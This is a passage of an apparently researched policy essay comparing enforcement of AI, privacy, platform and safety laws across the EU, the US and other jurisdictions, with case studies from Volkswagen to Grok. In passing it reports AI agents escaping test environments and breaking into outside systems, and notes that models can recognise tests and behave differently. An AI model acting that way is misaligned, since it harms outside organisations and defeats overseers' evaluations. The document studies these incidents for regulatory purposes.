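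The European Commission settled the practical details of its model evaluations in July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand a model's weights, its source code and the same access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could see which questions worried the regulator and train the model to do better on them.

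The Commission can hire independent experts for this work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months. This is a sensible guard against conflicts of interest, but it may leave fewer experts to choose from, because much of the experience in testing frontier models comes from working with the companies that build them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, already considered the pool of qualified evaluators very thin.

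As a last step, the Commission can require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments, and then make those commitments binding. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, it can skip most of this sequence and keep a model off the market after only a preliminary finding that the provider broke the law.

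The powers don't yet cover every model. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Because developers replace their models often, this exemption matters less than it would for cars or medicines.

### The requests of August 2026

Mätzler dates the EU's first information requests to AI companies to 24 August 2026. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the EU had already sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, so Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong.

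Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in October that the Commission had sent questions on safety to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and questions on copyright and training data to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Some reports say more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but Virkkunen's figures fit better with the Commission's own total of just over 30 for both groups.

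The safety questions covered how companies protect their models and buildings, particularly how they would stop a person or another AI system from stealing a model. The Commission also asked what access companies give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports. It included guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. The question about acting on recommendations is especially useful because a developer can commission an excellent evaluation and then ignore it.

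The copyright group consisted of companies that hadn't published a detailed summary of their training data and hadn't taken part in the informal dialogues. Finding them took no technical skill, since anyone can see that a summary is missing.

The requests followed incidents in which AI models attacked outside systems. In mid-July an autonomous agent built on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying officials were in close contact with both companies. The Commission at first refused to name any recipients. On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's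 *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had confirmed they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms.

The Commission didn't send requests to every provider because, Virkkunen explained, it had already held close dialogue with some of them. A request therefore doesn't necessarily mean that officials suspect a violation. The Commission has said that it will trust companies that signed the Code of Practice more and ask non-signatories for more information, which gives Meta, the best-known non-signatory, a reason to sign.

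By early December the Commission had not announced any evaluation, corrective measure or fine as a result of the requests. Three months is too short to conclude much from that. When the Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act against large online platforms in 2023, it opened several cases quickly, and Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine within a year.

### Staff, money and the power to compel

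The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). With about ten companies in the safety group, the unit has roughly four people per company. Those four have to read the company's risk reports, follow up on its incidents and understand a model that may change every few months.

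The Office's workload is also growing. A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act made it the sole supervisor of many AI systems inside the largest online platforms. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Office does have outside help from the 60-member scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser at Oxford. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the adviser's appointment.

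Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, so it probably has more people able to test a frontier model than the EU's AI Office does. AISI's predecessor started in 2023 with £100 million. The European Commission initially set aside about €46.5 million for the AI Office. In 2024, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates advanced models. These budgets cover different periods and tasks, but the American one was clearly small.

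Of the three bodies, only the AI Office can compel a developer to do anything. AISI and CAISI rely on agreements with companies, which cooperate because they get free expert testing and want good relations with the government. Both can lose access to models for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, but it had reversed the request by October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

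A voluntary tester with a hundred specialists, such as AISI, may discover far more about a model than a regulator with strong powers but few staff, such as the AI Office. But AISI can't check a company's records to follow up a suspicion unless the company agrees.

### What outsiders can add

Incident reports take the least work for a regulator because the company gathers the information, but they depend on the company reporting against its own interest. A developer has a strong reason to be open when its model has attacked someone else, since the victim may speak first. It has less reason to report a model that misbehaves on the company's own servers and harms nobody, because the company may be the only one who knows.

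An incident can also go unreported if the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. New York's and Illinois's new laws probably wouldn't have covered either of the July break-ins, whereas the EU's Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

The US federal government has also moved towards compulsory reporting. On 9 October 2026, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, a change for an administration that had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety rules. But a task force can't make law, so the demand binds a company only as far as an existing statute or government contract supports it.

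Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. The AI Office has a whistleblower tool that lets people who work with AI providers send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. On a small safety team, though, the details in a whistleblower's report may identify who wrote it.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the Office, but they have to give their names. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the model's provider can gain access to the complaint when it defends itself. A small software firm may not want to accuse the supplier it depends on, and it sees only part of what that supplier does. It would notice missing documentation, but not a skipped test for biological weapons risk.

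In the autumn of 2026, two developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

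Anthropic compared its METR evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank examiner works for the state and has a legal right to be there, while METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation. They could still be very useful, since someone who sees daily work can notice that a test never happened, and a visitor with a list of questions probably can't. The limits on publication are reasonable if they cover only security details and trade secrets, but outside readers can't check what a company has redacted.

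### Volkswagen and the road test

Older industries offer better evidence than AI on how violations are detected, because investigators have had time to establish who knew what. For example, the United States and the European Union had both banned the kind of emissions cheating Volkswagen used, but only US regulators caught it.

The United States and the EU both prohibited defeat devices, which weaken a car's pollution controls outside official tests. But Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars kept their emissions within the limit during the test, but on the road they released far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

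Volkswagen's emissions cheating came to light through a study that was not looking for violations. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. It expected these cars to be cleaner than European ones and hoped to use the results to argue for cleaner cars in Europe. It hired a team at West Virginia University, which fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them through California and beyond.

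Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, so their pollution controls could evidently work and a simple mechanical fault was unlikely.

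The researchers didn't accuse Volkswagen of cheating, but California's regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency began asking questions. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update. California then tested repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. The two agencies told Volkswagen they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models until it could explain why. In September 2015 the company admitted to using a defeat device.

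About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, most of them in Europe. European officials had less excuse than American ones for missing it, because the Commission's own research centre had published measurements showing high on-road emissions from diesel cars in 2011. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that national authorities had not looked for defeat devices even though they knew about the gap between road and laboratory emissions. Most had attributed the gap to an unrealistic laboratory test, and because this was partly true, it was easier for them not to look further.

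Europe's system also gave national authorities little reason to be strict. A carmaker could choose which member state approved a model, and the approval counted across the whole EU. An authority that questioned carmakers closely might lose their business to another country's authority. The Commission could not then retest cars and fine manufacturers itself. The AI Act avoids this weakness by giving the Commission sole responsibility for supervising general-purpose models.

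### The 737 MAX and delegated checks

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had much more power over Boeing than the West Virginia researchers had over Volkswagen, because no new type of airliner can carry passengers in the United States without the agency's approval. But the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

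The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated the plane was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare conditions at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. The FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual didn't know about that change.

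A 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure on the aircraft's design and certification described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation. Boeing judged that such a delay could be catastrophic. Several employees with delegated authority knew of the result, but none of them told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the delegated employees who answered said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

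A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, the EU a day later and the FAA the day after that. China's regulator deserves credit for acting quickly, but it too had let the plane keep flying after the first crash.

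There are good reasons to let a manufacturer's employees check its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and American aviation became very safe during decades in which the FAA relied on them. A regulator that repeated every calculation would need thousands more engineers. The problem at Boeing was that the employees who did the checking depended on the company for their pay and careers, and had too little protection when they disagreed with it. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve these employees individually and banning manufacturers from interfering with their work.

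California's SB 53 relies even more heavily on the developer, because it doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve a model before release. METR's evaluators at Anthropic are more independent than Boeing's delegates because they work for METR rather than Anthropic, but unlike the delegates, they can't refuse approval.

### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates hiring software, shows how little a regulator may find if it waits for complaints. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For example, if it selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75. Employers must also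 publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested compliance by having 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The investigators found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because the researchers couldn't tell how many of the employers had broken the law. The rule covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An employer that decides it is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone, so a missing audit may mean a violation, an exemption or no software at all.

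New York City mostly waited for complaints about hiring software, though it could have asked employers about their use of it. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints in about two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, operators sent three quarters of them to the wrong place. Routing every call correctly might not have produced many more complaints, because rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them.

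The state auditors also reviewed 32 companies that the city department had already examined. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real violations, the department had detected about 6 percent of the violations at the companies it reviewed.

A small change to the law, requiring employers to file a short statement when they considered a tool exempt, would have made the city's job easier. Staying silent would then be a violation, and the city could check a sample of the statements. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for large AI models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10^25 operations, so a developer that believes it is below that threshold takes a risk by not reporting.

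### Where the evidence came from

California's regulator caught Volkswagen because it had measurements that didn't come from the company, taken under conditions the company hadn't chosen. The FAA missed the flaws in the 737 MAX even though it could ground aircraft, and New York City also did worse than California even though it could fine employers, so legal power doesn't explain the difference. California's power mattered later, when Volkswagen had run out of explanations and needed approval for the next year's cars.

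Luck also played a large part. Volkswagen's software had been on American roads for about five years before a research group with a different purpose happened to test it. All three cases are known because someone eventually exposed them. This comparison can't include violations that nobody found, so it probably makes detection look easier than it is.

The AI Office's requests of August 2026 resemble the questions that American officials put to Volkswagen in 2014. Both rely on the company's own account, and a false account can go undetected for a long time if nobody tests it. The Office's power to evaluate models is closer to the road test, especially when evaluators have employee-level access and the provider can't watch them. Even then, AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did, but without anyone having programmed them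 to do so. Evaluators would need to compare test results with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

The AI Office can test a model for compliance only when the provider's answers are insufficient, so a provider could prevent an evaluation by giving a detailed, plausible but false answer. For the most capable models, the Office can avoid this problem by testing them to investigate a systemic risk, even if it has no reason to distrust the provider.

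## How violations are punished and whether fines are paid

After finding a violation, a regulator has to decide the case, defend its decision in court and collect any fine. The AI Act is too new to show how often European regulators will manage this with AI developers. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers many of the same companies and has a much longer record because it has applied since May 2018.

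European regulators had imposed €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by 10 January 2026, about €1.2 billion of it in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed more than half of the total and has collected about 0.5% of the amount it imposed.

### Why so many cases go to Ireland

Under the GDPR, a company that operates across Europe answers mainly to one national regulator, its lead authority, in the country where it has its main European office. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple all chose Ireland. If an Austrian complains about Facebook, the Irish regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the regulators in the other countries concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, a board of all the national regulators settles the dispute and the Irish regulator issues the final decision.

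This arrangement spares companies thirty conflicting rulings on the same product. But it also lets a company choose its regulator by choosing where to put its headquarters. Europe's car approvals had a similar weakness before the Volkswagen scandal. Regulators in the other countries can correct a lenient draft decision. In December 2020 Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp at most €50 million for telling users too little about how it used their data. Other regulators objected, the board told Ireland to raise the amount, and in August 2021 Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million.

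Decisions take years. The inquiry numbers in the Data Protection Commission's *Fines* table appear to show the month each case opened. If so, the nine fines above €5 million with such numbers took between 19 months and more than six years to decide, with a median of 40 months. Some complainants wait even longer. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* describes a person who complained about Meta on the day the GDPR took effect. In January 2025, the EU's General Court was still ruling on whether Ireland had to investigate part of that complaint.

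In 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, or up to 27 months if the case is complex. Most of the nine large Irish cases took longer than that. The regulation does not cover appeals.

PPC Land cites official figures showing that only 1.3 percent of GDPR cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. The rate is low partly because many complaints are trivial or end with the company fixing the problem. Portugal's record is harder to excuse, because in 2025 its regulator carried out 244 inspections and opened 88 penalty proceedings but issued only two fines, totaling €47,000. The regulator partly blames a procedure that requires defendants to file paper originals and duplicates, which its staff then have to scan.

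### Fines that wait for the courts

Under Irish law, a company doesn't have to pay a fine until a court confirms it. The company has 28 days to appeal, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026), and the fine can't be collected until the appeal ends. As of April 2026, whether a fine had been paid depended almost entirely on its size.

| Size of fine | Fines imposed | Fines collected | Amount imposed | Amount collected |
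| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above €5 million | 12 | 1 | €4,034.5 million | €17 million |
| Below €1 million | 23 | 20 | €3.8 million | €3.1 million |

Schools, councils, a credit union and a courier firm were among those that paid the small fines. All twelve large fines were against technology companies, and eleven were under appeal. Those eleven include the three largest: €1.2 billion against Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, €530 million against TikTok over data transfers to China, and €405 million against Instagram over children's data. A fine against WhatsApp was still unpaid almost five years after the decision.

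The privacy group noyb says that Ireland has in practice not enforced the GDPR against large American companies. The regulator told The Irish Times that the law forbids it to collect fines during an appeal (*Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, 2026), so it is unfair to blame the regulator for those unpaid fines. The Irish legislature could change this by making companies pay first and claim the money back if they win. Noyb has a stronger case about how slowly the regulator investigates.

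An order issued with a fine can change what a company does even if the fine is unpaid. Ireland fined Meta €390 million at the end of 2022 for treating personalised advertising as part of its contract with users. Meta changed its legal justification, and in November 2023 it began asking Europeans to either consent to personalised ads or pay for a subscription. The €1.2 billion decision changed much less. It ordered Meta to stop data transfers to the United States, but a new agreement between the EU and the United States made them lawful before the deadline.

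### Fines from Brussels

The European Commission itself enforces two newer laws against the largest technology companies. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how dominant companies treat competitors and customers, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to limit the harm that spreads through them. The Commission has moved somewhat faster because it does not have to wait for a lead authority.

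| Company and law | Opened | Decided | Fine | What the company changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple, DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | €500 million | Let app developers link to outside offers, but with new fees |
| Meta, DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | €200 million | Agreed to offer a free option with less personalised ads from January 2026 |
| Google, DMA | March 2024 | July 2026 | €890 million | Began testing new search layouts and proposed new app store terms |
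| X, DSA | December 2023 | December 2025 | €120 million | Promised a better advertising archive and free data access for researchers |

The Meta case concerned the choice between consent and payment that Meta introduced after the Irish decision. Seven years after the GDPR took effect, Meta and European regulators still disagreed about what counts as a free choice.

Google's €890 million fine consists of €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for stopping app developers from steering users to cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission gave Google extra time in early 2026 to improve its proposals and later described Google's search changes as substantial progress, according to IO+'s *Google ordered to pay €890M in EU antitrust ruling* (2026). The fine is about 0.3 percent of the 2024 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the law allows up to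 10 percent.

After the EU fined Google 890 million euros, the company had 60 days to comply or face further penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). Based on Alphabet's 2024 revenue, that is up to about $48 million a day, so three weeks of delay could cost about as much as the original fine.

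X has not yet made most of the changes it promised. The Commission accepted X's plan in 2026, although a board of national regulators had called it insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit.

Companies also appeal against the Commission's fines. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a fine, so the company has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. The Commission's older competition cases against Google suggest that most of the money survives appeal. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld a €2.42 billion fine over shopping results, and the General Court annulled another of €1.49 billion. In July 2026 the highest court upheld €4.125 billion of a €4.343 billion fine from 2018 over the Android operating system. About 79 percent of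 the total from the three fines survived, after appeals that lasted between five and eight years.

American pressure may also delay decisions. Kirkwood (2026), in *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine*, cites reports that the Commission delayed the Google decision because it was concerned about President Trump's reaction. EU officials denied this. The Commission still announced the fine while new US tariffs were looming, so the threat didn't stop the case.

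### WhatsApp's fine in the formula

The WhatsApp case shows that much of an expected penalty is guesswork, even when the fine is public. The table fills in the formula as WhatsApp might have if it had known the size of the fine in advance.

| Term | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d (detection) | 1.0 | Assumption: anyone could read WhatsApp's privacy notice |
| s (sanction) | 0.5 | Assumption: no published figure covers violations by large companies |
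| r (share collected) | 0.8 | Assumption, borrowed from Google's three competition fines; WhatsApp had paid nothing by April 2026 |
| k (rule still applies) | 1.0 | Observed so far; assumes that the GDPR's duty stays in force |
| F (fine) | €225 million | Observed |

These values give an expected penalty of €90 million. Delay lowers it further. Suppose WhatsApp pays in August 2028, seven years after the decision, earns 8 percent a year on the money until then, and is charged no interest by the state. The expected penalty is then worth about €53 million at the time of the decision, or 23 cents per euro of the fine.

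The uncertain terms matter far more than the delay. Setting s to 1.3 percent, the share of all GDPR cases that end in a fine, would reduce the €90 million to €2.3 million. Setting r to Ireland's collection rate to date would reduce it to about €0.6 million. Neither substitution is sensible, because the 1.3 percent includes every minor complaint and the collection rate treats each pending appeal as a win for the company. But a company's lawyers could defend quite a wide range of values, and no regulator publishes s, the most important term.

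### The Facebook order

In the United States, the largest privacy penalty took about two years from the start of the investigation to payment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating Facebook in March 2018, after news that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. The FTC concluded that Facebook had broken a 2012 privacy order. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. A judge approved the settlement in April 2020, and Facebook paid that month.

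The settlement also imposed 20 years of duties on Facebook. The company had to review the privacy risks of each new product, create an independent privacy committee on its board and let an outside assessor examine its privacy programme every two years. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally, and a false certification could expose him to civil and criminal penalties.

Facebook paid quickly because it settled. In return, the FTC dropped other claims it knew about and let Facebook settle without admitting wrongdoing. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly because it didn't require the company to change its business model. But Facebook's continuing duties under the settlement gave the FTC a second chance to find problems. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the order, based partly on gaps that the assessor had found. Meta challenged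 that proceeding in court.

American states have since negotiated a larger payment from the same company, which a court must still approve. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced a proposed settlement between Meta and 51 attorneys general that would require Meta to change Instagram and Facebook within months. The states had sued in October 2023. European regulators rarely get paid this fast, but a settlement means that no court rules on what the law required.

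### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's privacy regulator was among the first to act against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the regulator temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. OpenAI restored access in late April after adding privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

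The fine came much later, in November 2024, when the regulator ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month publicity campaign. The regulator found, among other things, that OpenAI had failed to report the breach and had no proper legal basis for using personal data in training. A Rome court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering any of those findings.

The court ruled this way because authority over the case had passed from Italy to Ireland. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT, so each country could act on its own. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the breach, and in February 2024 Ireland's regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European base. Under a 2019 opinion from the European board of regulators, an unfinished case moves to the country where the company has its new base. Other countries sent their OpenAI files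 to the Irish regulator, but Italy, which had formally charged OpenAI only 20 days before the change, decided to continue its case.

The court made no finding on whether OpenAI opened the Irish office to escape Italy, and many American companies open offices in Dublin for other reasons. Still, Italy would have kept its case if it had ruled within eleven months of the breach. The AI Act removes this risk for general-purpose models, because the Commission supervises them wherever the provider has its office.

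Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts the OpenAI decision as Europe's only GDPR fine over generative AI, but Italy also fined Luka, the company behind the Replika chatbot, €5 million in 2025. The emergency ban changed OpenAI's conduct within weeks, while the company's fine produced nothing.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs collected online without permission. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total about €96 million, and Clearview has disregarded the decisions. The privacy group Noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025, hoping that prosecutors could act against the company's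 managers after the fines had proved ineffective.

Clearview has no European office and no significant assets there for a regulator to seize. In the United States, where it does have assets, it settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law in 2022 and agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses. Large AI developers are easier to punish than Clearview because they want to sell to European customers. But a company that has no staff or revenue in Europe and releases a model's weights for free download might respond as Clearview did.

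### How much an AI developer could owe

The AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is lower than the maximum that most comparable laws set for large companies. The last column of the table shows the maximum fine under each law for a hypothetical company with worldwide revenue of €20 billion.

| Law | Who brings or decides the case | Highest fine | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
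| AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €600 million |
| AI Act, banned practices | Mostly national authorities | 7% or €35 million for large companies, whichever is higher | €1.4 billion |
| GDPR | National regulators | 4% or €20 million, whichever is higher | €800 million |
| DSA | European Commission | 6% | €1.2 billion |
| DMA | European Commission | 10%, or 20% for repeated violations | €2 billion |
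| Britain's Online Safety Act | Ofcom | 10% or £18 million, whichever is higher | €2 billion |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general, in court | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |

For a large company, the maximum fine is much higher under the AI Act than under SB 53. Such a company would have to commit hundreds of separate violations of SB 53 before its potential fines approached the AI Act's maximum. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million during drafting, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

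The Commission had not fined any provider under the AI Act by early December 2026. If a case opened that month took as long as the Google case under the DMA, it would end in April 2029. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. The Commission's power to restrict a model while a case is open may therefore matter more than the fine.

### California's case against OpenAI

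No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026 either. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. It argued that OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk but had not applied safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A law that holds a company to its own commitments is hard to apply when the company also interprets them.

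None of SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules covered the attack on Hugging Face that July, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. The company wanted the extension to cover only conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

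California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September without waiting for an amendment, and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine that courts have applied to problems ranging from polluted rivers to lead paint. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an insecure environment, and that the company has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

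Bonta seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices. The requested order for secure testing and proper monitoring is the remedy most likely to change OpenAI's conduct.

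Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. No court has tested either account.

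The suit came four months after the attack, so general laws can be quicker to use than new ones. They are also less predictable, because a developer can tell from SB 53 which documents it must produce but can't know in advance what a San Francisco judge will consider an unfair way to test an AI model.

### Grok in five jurisdictions

Regulators around the world faced almost the same violation in the winter of 2025–26. The social media platform X had let its users ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real people, and many users asked it to undress the people shown. FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, about 23,000 of which depicted children.

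The table counts days from 29 December 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Legal power used | Days to first action | Outcome by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Digital Services Act | 10 (order to keep documents); 28 (formal investigation) | No decision |
| Britain | Online Safety Act | 7 (demand for an explanation); 14 (formal investigation) | Narrower investigation; no provisional finding |
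| California | State laws on intimate images, child abuse images and unfair competition | 16 (investigation); 18 (cease-and-desist letter) | No penalty announced |
| Indonesia | Ministry rules for online services | 12 (block on Grok) | Block lifted after 22 days, with conditions |
| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act | 5 (formal notice); 13 (block on Grok) | Block lifted after 12 days |

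All five acted within about two weeks, but only Indonesia and Malaysia restricted the service. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, can't block a site itself, but in the most serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block it (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Before it can fine X, Ofcom must send the company a provisional finding and consider its reply. In October 2026 it was still gathering evidence (Ofcom, 2026, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*).

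The EU has been no quicker, even though the duties are unusually clear. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X's risk reports had never assessed Grok. She asks what Europe can expect in disputes over more contested content if it can't enforce the law when the images show child abuse. In December the EU began to enforce a specific ban on AI tools that undress people in images, but this does little to speed up the case that prompted the ban.

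It is difficult to say which government changed X's behaviour. X limited image editing to paying users on 9 January, before Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the Virginia attorney general alleges that this raised the app's purchase revenue by 18 percent in a day. By the time X said on 14 January that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing, both countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened its case and California had just announced its own. Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools* notes that the 14 January limit applied only where such images were illegal. Countries that already had a law against them therefore got more protection.

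The problem continued after that. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November, and Virginia says its investigators had recently got Grok to sexualise ordinary photographs without asking whether the subject consented. Ofcom secured some smaller changes without fining anyone. For example, its investigators found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography on X, and the company fixed the fault.

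The comparison is weak evidence about regime type because it includes no clear autocracy. Indonesia and Malaysia both hold competitive elections, though both are near the boundary between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy. They differ from Britain in this case in that their officials could block a service without asking a judge. This power protects people quickly when the official is right, but it also makes it easier to silence a critic, and five responses to one scandal can't show how often that happens.

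Democracies can also act fast if they give a regulator emergency powers and let the courts review the decision afterwards. Italy did this in 2023 and took ten days to ban ChatGPT, two fewer than Indonesia took to block Grok.

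## How long rules stay in force

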